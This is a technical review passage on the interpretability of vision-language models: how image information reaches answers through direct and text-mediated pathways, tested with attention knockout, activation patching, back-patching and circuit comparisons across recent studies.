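Chameleon did worse on every task without the end-of-image token than without all the others. The paper concludes that this single token dominates in both models, but Emu3 did worse on VQAv2 when the image tokens were hidden instead. The end-of-image token comes before the question, so its vector is the same whatever the user asks. For the model to answer any question about the running example from this vector alone, the vector would have to hold both shapes with their colours and positions. A crowded picture may contain too much for one vector,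 which would explain why answering questions depends more on the image tokens than captioning does.

LLaVA-OneVision barely needed the end-of-image token, and the three other models with a pretrained language model behaved similarly. Its score of 0.00 on VQAv2 calls for caution, because many questions in that benchmark have a yes/no answer and a model that guessed would get some right. The knockout probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all, in addition to removing the picture.

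The knockout could also have done damage in Chameleon and Emu3 just by redistributing attention, but another experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers left attention open and copied the end-of-image vector from a picture of one animal into the model's run on a picture of another. The copied animal became more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, while the same operation had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The token's content therefore influences Chameleon's and Emu3's output about the picture.

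Serra and colleagues suggest that the single gate arises from training on image generation, training from scratch, and using low-level image codes. Image generation alone isn't enough, because Janus and VILA-U, which start from a pretrained language model, also generate images but spread the information over many tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 both train from scratch and use low-level image codes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two factors.

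### How long the model needs the image tokens

If the text tokens take over the visual information at some depth, later layers should be able to do without the image. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested this in models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families. They first measured how the image tokens change with depth. One measure, the effective rank, uses the normalised eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of dot products between tokens:

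$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

This measure equals 1 if all tokens lie along one direction and $n$ if they spread evenly over $n$ directions. On this and two related measures, image tokens settled into a narrow range after a brief adjustment, while text tokens kept changing throughout the network.

In a second experiment, the researchers combined image tokens from an early layer with text tokens from a later one and ran the remaining layers on the combination. The captions kept nearly the same meaning, with a similarity close to 1 even when the two layers were far apart. When the researchers instead combined early text tokens with late image tokens, the captions got worse as the gap between the layers grew.

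Deleting the image tokens after a chosen layer had a different effect. Early deletion harmed single-token multiple-choice answers fairly little but made captions much worse. Captions came close to those of the intact model only when the image tokens remained until late in the network. Writing out a chain of reasoning made the models more dependent on the image. With early deletion, they chose the right answer less often after reasoning than when they answered immediately.

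Together, these results suggest that later layers need access to the image tokens more than they need to process them further. They also suggest that the model can use image tokens without the drift towards object words that Neo and colleagues observed, since early tokens would otherwise be poor substitutes for late ones. The substitution test has two weaknesses, however. The text tokens may already have collected most of what the caption needs before a late substitution, and a similarity score for whole captions can miss a wrong colour or a missing object.

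A different intervention also points to the middle layers. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) keeps every image token but replaces its queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs in selected layers with averages over 100 examples. Each image token retains the content it had on entering those layers, but other tokens can get only averaged information from it there. Doing this in many early and late layers reduced accuracy little, but extending it into the middle layers reduced accuracy much more. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive band was around layers 14–21. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the method kept about 94% of the original accuracy with 55% less computation. Some losses were larger than average. LLaVA-1.6-7B fell from 60.1% to 52.4% on questions about text in photographs, but stayed at about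 64% on diagrams.

The tolerance of early layers seems to contradict the result of Zhang and colleagues, who saw the largest drop when they blocked attention in the first few layers. Different measures may explain part of this, because an answer can lose 60% of its probability and still be the most likely one. The side effect of knockout may also contribute. In InternVL2-76B, generated words attended strongly to the image in the first few layers, and if LLaVA's question tokens do the same, blocking that attention would change their vectors considerably. Replacing the contents with averages is gentler because it keeps the image's typical contribution. The early drop may therefore overstate how much information about the particular picture the question tokens take in there.

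It is also unclear how deep into the model image tokens are needed for descriptions. Ghosh and colleagues found that captions need image tokens until the late layers, but *What's in the Image?* blocked access to the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards with hardly any loss. When it allowed access only in layers 20–40, F1 scores were still 0.75–0.81. The two studies used different models and scored the captions differently.

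### Removing the signal for written text

Ablation can also remove particular directions from a vector and leave the rest. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, did this for text in photographs, such as signs and labels. They painted over the text in a copy of each photograph and recorded how the model's vectors differed between the two versions. They then found the few directions along which these differences varied most and removed them from every token at a given layer, much as Saini and colleagues removed the directions common to text from image tokens.

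In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction at layer 17 explained 72.9% of the variance in the differences. Removing the directions at the most sensitive layer lowered text-reading accuracy by 69.6 points in this model, 44.3 in Phi-4 and 75.3 in InternVL3.5-4B. As a control, removing directions obtained by painting over areas without text lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Such a small number of directions is unlikely to encode which of thousands of words a sign contains. The directions may instead indicate that there is text to read, or enable later layers to read it. The experiment shows that they are necessary for reading, but not that the model stores the words in them. It also doesn't show which tokens matter, because the researchers removed the directions from both image and text tokens.

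The removal was more selective in some models than in others. With five directions removed in layers 17–19, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 2 points on spatial questions and gained 1 on general questions about photographs, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 14 on the general questions. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction at layer 2 reduced accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0%, so the direction was clearly used for more than reading. Steinberg and Gal also report that Qwen3-VL-4B counted objects better without the signal, and suggest that reading interferes with other visual processing. That result is doubtful because the same intervention, removing five directions at layer 19, improves counting by 4.8 points in one of the paper's tables and by 0.2 in another.

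The sensitive layers also varied by model and benchmark. They were in the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B but near the input in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B. The paper attributes this difference to DeepStack, which feeds visual features into several layers. But Qwen3-VL-2B also uses DeepStack, and it was most sensitive at layer 26 of 28. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive layer was 18 on one benchmark, 30 on a second and 4 on a third.

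### When a damaged model uses another route

Qwen3-VL-8B still read 42.3% of the text correctly after five directions were removed at its most sensitive layer. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the larger model encodes the signal redundantly. Redundancy is a problem for every experiment of this kind. If the final token can get "square" from either the image tokens or the question tokens, blocking only one source won't change the answer. Each source then appears unnecessary, although blocking both would make the model fail.

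Salazar and colleagues saw models compensate in this way when they closed the direct pathway. Training can also create other pathways. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 with the end-of-image token hidden, the models learned to pass visual information through other tokens, and their scores without the token approached those of the intact models. Ghosh and colleagues deleted the image tokens and then fine-tuned the model, which recovered much of the lost caption quality but less of the lost accuracy on charts.

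A small drop after a knockout is therefore ambiguous. To find out which route an intact model relies on, researchers have to leave both routes open and send conflicting information through them.

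## Swapping activations between two images

Researchers use activation patching to make the routes support different answers. They run the model on two pictures with different correct answers, copy some vectors from one run into the other, and check which picture the resulting answer matches.

Suppose the original picture $x$ shows the red square to the left of the blue circle, and a counterfactual picture $\tilde x$ shows a red triangle in the square's place. The question is "What is left of the circle?" for both. At layer $\ell$, the researchers replace the vectors at a chosen set of positions $S$ and keep the rest:

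$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde x_k) & \text{if } k \in S \\ h_\ell(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. $S$ can contain the image tokens, the query tokens or the final token. Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score. It gives the share of the difference between the two runs that the swap closes. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_{\text{cf}}$ and $p_{\text{swap}}$ be the probability of the counterfactual answer in the original run, in the counterfactual run and after the swap:

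$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{cf}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "triangle" a probability of 0.02 for the picture of the square and 0.92 for the picture of the triangle. If swapping the query tokens at layer 15 raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.65, the score is $(0.65 - 0.02)/(0.92 - 0.02) = 0.70$. If swapping the image tokens at the same layer raises it only to 0.11, the score is 0.10. The answer would then depend mostly on the information in the query tokens by layer 15.

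Swapping activations between two images tests whether a model uses a source of information, whereas deletion tests whether the model needs it. If both the image tokens and the query tokens encode the shape, swapping one group's activations makes the two groups encode different shapes, and the answer shows which group the model uses.

A common variant starts from a damaged picture instead of a second picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component to its value from the clean run. With $\Delta$ as the score of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, the normalised effect is

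$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

This measure resembles the restoration score, but the restoration score uses noise instead of a second image. Because noise doesn't support a rival answer, the restoration score can make a route seem important even if the model normally ignores it.

### Three tasks and two routes

Salazar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three tasks: naming a shape or an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), and saying where an object is in the picture (localization). The synthetic pictures contain one or two coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, and the two pictures in a pair differ only in the property the question is about. For photographs, the researchers either mirrored the picture to swap left and right or paired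 pictures of different objects that suit the same question, such as "What is the person holding?". They used only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures.

They first swapped the query tokens' activations in all layers at once, so that the activations of the query tokens and the image tokens came from different images. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the query tokens' image in three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

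| Task | Pictures | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

The remaining answers followed the image tokens. Recognition therefore relies on the direct pathway, while spatial relations rely on the text-mediated one. Only 56–73 pairs of photographs were available for recognition, but the result is so one-sided that the small sample hardly matters.

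Swapping activations one layer at a time shows at which layers the information moves between tokens. For spatial relations, the answer followed the swapped image tokens in early layers, the swapped query tokens in middle layers and the swapped final token in the last layers. For recognition, swapping the query tokens had no effect at any layer. InternVL3.5 and LLaVA showed broadly the same patterns, with somewhat lower scores.

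Query tokens can score zero and still contribute to the answer. Suppose the final token's preference for "square" over "triangle", measured in log-odds, is the sum of 10 from the image tokens and 3 from the query tokens. Swapping the query tokens changes their contribution from 3 to −3, which reduces the total from 13 to 7, but the probability of "triangle" is then only about 0.001. The swap identifies the dominant source but can miss a weaker one that normally agrees with it.

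Localization is unusual because Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 used the direct pathway for synthetic shapes but the text-mediated pathway for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the object mentioned in the question among the others in a photograph. Adding more shapes to the synthetic pictures would test this. LLaVA used the text-mediated pathway for both kinds of picture, so not all VLMs switch pathways.

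### Listing the possible answers

The prompt's wording can also change the route. In the experiments above, the recognition question ended with "Answer with a single word". When Salazar and colleagues ended it with a list of the possible shapes, swapping the query tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer to the shape in the other picture. Accuracy on the synthetic shapes was 100% with either ending, so difficulty can't explain the change. Rewording the question without listing answers left the route unchanged, and the two spatial tasks kept their usual routes even with a list.

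A plausible explanation is that the model compares each listed word with the picture and marks the one that fits. The swap can't confirm this, because the researchers exchanged all the query tokens together. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers more precise evidence, although it used attention knockout and videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B had to choose between two Italian sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a cockroach or a loud noise had upset a girl.

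For spatial and causal details, blocking the whole prompt text from attending to the video lowered accuracy by 10.6–15.5 percentage points, roughly 80–90% of what the video added over answering from the text alone. Blocking only one of the two candidate sentences lowered accuracy by 2.6–8.8 points, while blocking only the instruction "Choose the correct description" lowered it by less than one point. Blocking the response itself from attending to the video, which corresponds to the direct pathway, lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Within the candidate sentences, nouns were among the words most affected. Visual information therefore seems to enter the text mainly at the words the model has to check against the video. On temporal details, both models scored below chance even with full access to the video, partly because they were biased toward certain time words, so those results are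 weak evidence about routes.

### The other route as a fallback

The query tokens contain the answer to open recognition questions, even though they don't determine it. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the query tokens from the run on the real picture in all layers. Qwen3-VL-4B then ranked the correct answer first among the permitted ones for every synthetic picture, about 95% of the spatial questions about photographs, and 82% of the recognition questions. With a plain black or white image instead of noise, the figure for recognition questions rose to 92%.

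On synthetic localization, the result depended on the measure. The restoration score was 0.08, although the correct direction always ranked first among the four permitted answers. When free to use any word, the model answered "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the correct direction. The query tokens evidently contained information that distinguished the four directions, but this wasn't enough to make the model name one.

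Attention knockouts also indicate that the model can do without the direct pathway. Blocking it in all layers changed Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.6 points across the tasks. Blocking the query tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points for spatial relations in photographs and 18.3 points for localization in photographs, but did not lower it for recognition of synthetic shapes.

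For spatial relations between synthetic shapes, the same knockout lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points, even though 98% of answers had followed the query tokens in the swap. The model still answered 89.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 25% without an image. The direct pathway may therefore also serve as a fallback for the text-mediated one. Or the information may have passed through special formatting tokens, which the researchers did not block.

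The results for LLaVA-1.5 are harder to explain. The swaps suggest that it recognises shapes through the direct pathway, but blocking that pathway lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points. Blocking the query tokens from attending to the image lowered its accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without a picture. That knockout may have disrupted the model more generally, for instance by removing any sign that a picture was present.

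The query tokens may also supply information that swapping can't detect, because swapping only detects information that differs between the two pictures. In a recognition pair, the two shapes have the same colour and position. If the final token needs the object's position from the query tokens to read the shape from the correct image tokens, swapping the query tokens would change nothing, but cutting them off from the image would make the model fail. Researchers could test this with pairs in which both the shape and its position differ.

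The two routes help to reconcile earlier studies. Neo and colleagues found direct reading with open questions, and when Salazar and colleagues reused those questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers followed the image tokens in 97% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found little direct reading, but their knockouts allow the text-mediated route to take over, and half of their question types contained the possible answers. A discrepancy remains between two results on LLaVA. Neo and colleagues reduced its performance by a third by blocking the final token's access to an object, while the broader knockout reduced its performance on shapes by only 0.5 points.

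### Blue bananas and the role of the task

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked VLMs the colour of objects pictured in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. In nine models, they replaced the vectors at one layer with vectors from a run on the same object in its usual colour, and counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one. Out of 100 pictures per model, swapping all tokens changed 60–84 answers, swapping only the image tokens changed 51–84, and swapping only the text tokens changed 0–2. On their own, these results seem to leave no role for the query tokens.

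Swapping all tokens gives no information about the chosen layer. Once every vector at that layer comes from the run on the yellow banana, the remaining layers continue that run, so the model must begin its answer as it would for a yellow banana. The results also don't support the paper's conclusion that the layer's influence is one-way. The paper reports that no answer changed in the opposite direction, but the inserted vectors always came from the object in its usual colour, so they would not be expected to make the model answer "blue".

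Swapping the image tokens alone had nearly the full effect in most of the models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, it changed only 57 answers, compared with 82 for swapping all tokens, and swapping the text tokens alone changed none. At least 25 answers therefore changed only when the researchers swapped both groups. Some information about the colour must already have been outside the image tokens, even though it wasn't enough to change the answer by itself.

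The choice of task probably explains most of the contrast with spatial relations. An open question about colour is close to recognition, and Salazar and colleagues also found that swapping the query tokens had no effect on recognition. The result could be misleading if the swap came before the query tokens had picked up the colour, but the chosen layer was only slightly earlier than the one at which the logit lens at the final token starts, on average, to favour the colour in the picture (12 against 13.5 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 18 against 19.8 in Qwen2-VL-7B). If the colour normally passed through the query tokens, it should have reached them by the chosen layer.

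The timing also explains why swapping only the final token changed at most 1% of answers. Information about the colour had probably not reached that token yet, since Salazar and colleagues found that swapping it does work in late layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead conclude that this kind of swap, which is standard for text-only models, fails in VLMs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches the last token for a different purpose. Both of its runs use the same altered picture, but the model answers from the picture in one and from prior knowledge in the other. Swapping between them therefore tests what decides the conflict, and cannot locate the colour.

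Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mainly claim that a model which calls a blue banana yellow has encoded the blue, but its prior knowledge outweighs it. Their probes support the claim that the model encodes the colour. A tenth of the way through the network, probes recovered the colour well in all seven of the smaller models, and with almost the same confidence when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The evidence for what decides the answer is weaker. The paper reports a correlation of 0.847 between a model's success rate and the gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer. But it counts an answer as a success when the picture's colour has the higher score at that layer, so this definition largely guarantees a strong correlation.

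### When image tokens stop affecting the answer

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured how deep into the network swapping image tokens still works. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs and selected multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly for the clean photograph but not for the degraded one. They then restored the image tokens at layer $\ell$ to their clean values. With $R_{\text{img}}(\ell)$ as the share of answers this corrects and $R_{\text{img}}(\text{in})$ as the share corrected by restoring them at the connector input, the repair limit is

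$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : \frac{R_{\text{img}}(\ell)}{R_{\text{img}}(\text{in})} < 0.5\right\}$$

In the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens corrected 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the text tokens corrected 1–3%. In the deepest layer tested, restoring the image tokens corrected 0–2%, and restoring the text tokens corrected 99–100%. The table shows where each kind of restoration crosses 50% on MMBench, a general benchmark of questions about images. The decimals come from interpolation between layers.

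| Model | Layers | Text restoration starts to work | Image restoration stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

The paper describes the layers between the two crossings as a redundancy band. In these layers, either the image tokens or the text tokens alone can usually restore the answer, so a deletion test would make each group look unnecessary.

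According to the study, two tests that look different can be the same. Restoring the text tokens in the degraded run combines degraded image tokens with clean text tokens. Damaging the image tokens in the clean run produces the same combination, and the remaining layers process it in the same way. A researcher who finds that the text tokens are sufficient and that the image tokens are unnecessary has therefore made only one observation.

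These crossings do not distinguish the direct pathway from the text-mediated one. Bhutani and colleagues count the final token as a text token, and by the last layer the answer always depends on that token alone. Restoring "text" would therefore eventually work even if the final token had received all its visual information directly from the image.

The repair limits help test whether the prompt explains the colour results, because two of the models appear in both studies. In one experiment, Bhutani and colleagues took image tokens from noisy photographs that a restoration program had cleaned up, and inserted them at different layers. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 10 of Qwen2-VL, these tokens corrected 39% and 69% of the answers that clean image tokens could correct at the input. At layers 12 and 18, they corrected 0% and 9%. Yet in the colour study, image tokens changed 77 and 57 out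 of 100 answers at about the same two layers.

Image tokens therefore seem to matter for longer when the model answers an open colour question than when it chooses from a list. This fits the finding that listing the answers favours the text-mediated pathway. The two studies also used different pictures and asked about different properties, so the list may not be the only reason for the difference.

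Image tokens remain readable after they stop affecting the answer. In five models, restoring them at the deepest layer tested corrected at most 1.2% of answers, but probes on the image tokens of degraded photographs still reached 79–89% of their accuracy on clean ones. In their lens experiments, Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA's image tokens decoded best into object names at around layer 26, long after the repair limit for multiple-choice questions. The model therefore doesn't seem to need image tokens in that word-like form, at least for such questions.

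### Why a text position does not imply a text format

Once visual information has reached the query tokens, it is tempting to say that the model has translated the picture into language. This confuses where the information is with what form it takes. When a query token with vector $t$ attends to image tokens $p_i$, with attention weights $\alpha_i$, a single attention head adds

$$t' = t + \sum_i \alpha_i W_O W_V\, p_i$$

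Here $W_O$ maps the values $W_V\, p_i$ back into the query token's vector. The formula leaves out normalisation and contributions from other tokens. The added part is a transformed mixture of image vectors. It may resemble what the model would add after processing the word "triangle", but the formula doesn't require this. It could also be a visual code that later layers have learned to use at text positions.

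Swapping query tokens between two images moves the whole vector $t'$, so it can change the answer regardless of the format in which $t'$ encodes visual information. When the prompt lists the possible shapes, the word "triangle" is already in the text, and the image may only need to add a signal that this option fits. For spatial relations, the answer is a position, so the query tokens could hold a symbolic index instead of a description. Salazar and colleagues cite separate evidence that the tokens naming an object carry its location.

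Recognition uses the direct pathway, but this does not rule out a text-like format. The LatentLens results suggest that the image tokens the final token reads may already be text-like.

The same caution applies to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), which divides the information that predicts the answer into four parts: unique to vision, unique to language, shared by both, and available only from their combination. In two LLaVA models, the part unique to language made up about 82% of this information at the layer where the model decides, and the part unique to vision about 6%. If "language" refers to the vectors at text positions, we would expect a high share once those positions have collected the visual information, whatever format they hold it in.

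A better test of format would swap activations between a picture and a text. Researchers could give the model the sentence "A red triangle is to the left of a blue circle", followed by the usual question, and copy the question's vectors into the run on the picture of the square. Suppose vectors from a picture of the triangle produce a restoration score of 0.70. A score of 0.65 with vectors from the sentence would be good evidence that the query tokens hold the shape in a format that pictures and text share. A score of 0.05 would suggest a modality-specific format, provided the sentence vectors work when copied into a run on another sentence.

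Researchers could instead add the difference between the vectors for "triangle" and "square" from two text runs, which would cancel the constant offset between modalities. As with the colour replacements in Chameleon, they would also have to rule out copying, for instance by asking how many sides the shape has. If the answer changed from four to three, later layers must have used the inserted vector as information about a shape. This result would still fit either a text-like format or a shared semantic one, and researchers would also need shapes that have no name to distinguish between them.

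## Comparing circuits for the same task in pictures and in words

Besides swapping activations between a picture and a text, researchers can compare the circuits a model uses to perform the same task on each. A circuit is the set of model parts that performs a task. If image tokens were equivalent to text from the start, we would expect the model to count cups in a photograph with much the same circuit it uses to count the word "cup" in a list.

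### What counts as a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal set of connected components that carries out the computation a task requires. A component is one attention head, or one neuron of a feed-forward network, at one position in the prompt. A head that matters at both a query token and the final token therefore counts as two components.

To find the components that matter, they pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the counterfactual one. Ideally, they would replace each component's activation $a_u$ with its value $a'_u$ from the counterfactual run and record how much $\mathrm{LD}$ changes. A model has far too many components for this, so they estimate the change from gradients:

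$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u} \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{LD}_i$ is the score difference when the input vectors lie $i/5$ of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the original. This method scores every component at once, but it is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate for components whose effect has a threshold.

The highest-scoring components form a candidate circuit $c$. To test it, the researchers run the original prompt with every component outside $c$ set to its counterfactual value. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives:

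$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{c} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

$\mathrm{LD}_{\text{all}}$ comes from the intact model and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}$ from a run in which every component has its counterfactual value. If these are 6 and −4, and the circuit alone gives 4.5, its faithfulness is $8.5/10 = 0.85$. Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. They used a quarter of the prompts to measure faithfulness and the rest to score components.

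### Largely different components

Each of the five tasks has two versions. The question is nearly the same in both, but the data it refers to is text in one and a picture in the other.

| Task | Data as text | Data as a picture | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven words, such as "book", "tree" and "cup" | A generated image of the objects | How many there are of one kind |
| Arithmetic | A calculation with two numbers | The calculation in black on white | The result |
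| Spatial ordering | A sentence giving the colours of four objects in a row | A rendered scene with four objects | The colour of, say, the third from the left |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | The sport, instrument or country |
| Sentiment | A description of a scene | A generated image of the scene | Happy, sad or neutral |

The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one. They then rescaled the result so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1. On average, the text and picture circuits shared 18% of their components. The normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query tokens and 38% at the final token.

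These percentages make the circuits look more separate than they are. If each circuit contained 100 of the 1,000 components at the query tokens, a normalised overlap of 12% would mean that they share about 28 components, and 38% would mean about 58, compared with 10 expected by chance. Unequal sizes also limit the score, because a circuit four times as large as another has an overlap of at most 25% with it, even if it contains the smaller one completely. Picture circuits made up a larger share of all components than text circuits in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For spatial ordering in Qwen2-VL, the picture circuit contained 8% of the components and the text circuit 2%.

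*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that inference tasks activated many of the same neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related text-only model. This doesn't contradict the low overlap of circuits, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, and because the study compared two models rather than two kinds of input to the same model.

### Which parts can stand in for each other

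Different components may still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts of the circuits. They divided each circuit into its components at the data ($D$), at the query tokens ($Q$) and at the final token ($G$). With $V$ for the picture circuit and $T$ for the text circuit, the score for exchanging the query parts is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[F\big(c_V^D \cup c_T^Q \cup c_V^G\big) + F\big(c_T^D \cup c_V^Q \cup c_T^G\big)\Big]$$

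They measured the first term on picture prompts and the second on text prompts. The exchange only changes which components keep their normal values and which get counterfactual ones. No activations move between the two kinds of prompt.

Exchanging the query parts or the final-token parts barely reduced faithfulness, but exchanging the data parts reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. Because image patches don't correspond to particular words, the researchers left the exchanged data components intact at every data position. This preserves more of the model than an exact match would, so a poor match between positions is unlikely to explain the drop in faithfulness.

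They conclude that different components at the query tokens perform the same function. But the overlap score counts every component equally, and the minority that the circuits share could account for most of the circuits' performance. Measuring the faithfulness of the shared components alone would distinguish between these explanations.

The query result is mild evidence that words and image tokens have a partly shared format. Components that suffice to read the relevant information from words also suffice to read it from image tokens, which would be surprising if the two had nothing in common. The data result is less informative about format. Even if both kinds of input ended up in the same format, the model would have to process them differently to get there, because image tokens arrive already contextualised and words do not.

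### Copying late image tokens into earlier layers

Since the circuits differ mainly in how they process the data, Nikankin and colleagues examined the data tokens. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity with any token of the equivalent text at the same layer. The average of these values rose slowly with depth. Image tokens resemble text most in layers that come after the query tokens have already received the relevant information from them.

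The researchers therefore tried to make the later image tokens available sooner, with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the model on the picture and question, and record all image tokens at a source layer, or at three or five neighbouring layers.
2. Run the same prompt again, and overwrite the image tokens at an earlier destination layer with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers process the prompt as usual and read the answer.
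4. Repeat this for many pairs of source and destination layers, and keep the pair that gives the highest accuracy.

Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. Without one large result, a 17.8-point gain for Pixtral on sentiment, the average would be about 3.7. Qwen2-VL's gain on sentiment was 2.1 points, or about five of 245 pictures. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs from VQAv2, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points in Qwen2-VL, 4.0 in Pixtral and 4.6 in Gemma. These gains are somewhat inflated because they come from the best pair of layers found in a large search.

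Back-patching provides causal evidence, which a rising similarity curve cannot, because it changes only the state of the image tokens at a given depth and keeps the picture, question and weights the same. If accuracy improves, the image-token states from later layers must contain something that the model can use but normally gets too late. Nikankin and colleagues argue that these later states help because they are more closely aligned with text.

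The gains might also come from extra computation, since the copied tokens pass through some layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, where the data are already text and any gain must come from the extra processing. These gains were smaller than those for pictures in about 79% of cases, but the text versions often left little room for improvement. Qwen2-VL and Gemma already solved about 99% of the arithmetic problems in text, and text accuracy on sentiment was above 97% in all three models. A fairer control would use text problems hard enough to match the accuracy on pictures. Repeating back-patching up to ten times gives better evidence that more computation doesn't help in general, because accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. The researchers attribute the decline to the vectors becoming less and less like those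 the layers normally receive.

Text alignment may not explain the gain, even if extra computation is ruled out. Image tokens from later layers have also exchanged more information with other patches and may represent whole objects better. These changes increase with depth, as does similarity to text, so copying a complete vector can't separate their effects. Some of the measured similarity may not even reflect content, since Wang and colleagues found that common measures could be high for noise. The best source layer also wasn't always late. For arithmetic and factual recall in Qwen2-VL, it was layer 11 of 28. To test text alignment, researchers could split the difference between an image token's late and early vectors into a component along directions that text uses and a remainder, then copy each back separately. If text alignment explains the gain, the first component should produce most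 of it.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, copied tokens in the opposite direction. They inserted image tokens from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B at layers 15–17, near the end of its 18 layers. They measured the change in the predicted next word by KL divergence, which is 0 when the prediction stays the same. The divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 when they did the same with text tokens. They conclude that image tokens already carry their meaning when they arrive and change little before the model retrieves them in late layers.

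The first half of this account fits the LatentLens results, but the copying experiment doesn't establish the second half. As in the similar substitution by Ghosh and colleagues, the text tokens may already have collected the visual information by layer 15. Inserting the early image tokens in the middle layers produced a larger divergence of 0.89, which suggests that the model reads them there. Inserting image tokens from an unrelated picture at layers 15–17 would show whether the model still uses image tokens at that depth. The comparison with text is also uneven because the text intervention overwrites the final token, from which the model makes its prediction. The study used only 100–200 samples per experiment. Its results are compatible with back-patching, since early image tokens may be adequate for most purposes even if later ones are better.

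### Recognition that comes too late for recall

Factual recall was the main exception to the benefit of back-patching. The gains were 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma. In Qwen2-VL and Gemma, the control did better for more than half of the layer pairs. This is surprising, because recalling a fact about a picture seems like a task that would suffer if image tokens became text-like too late.

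Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, explain why. To answer "In which country is the entity located?" about a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier, a VLM must first recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina, which the researchers call a two-hop problem. When the glacier is named in text, feed-forward networks in a language model's early layers retrieve facts about it at the name's tokens. If a VLM recognises the pictured glacier only in its middle layers, the early layers that retrieve these facts have already run.

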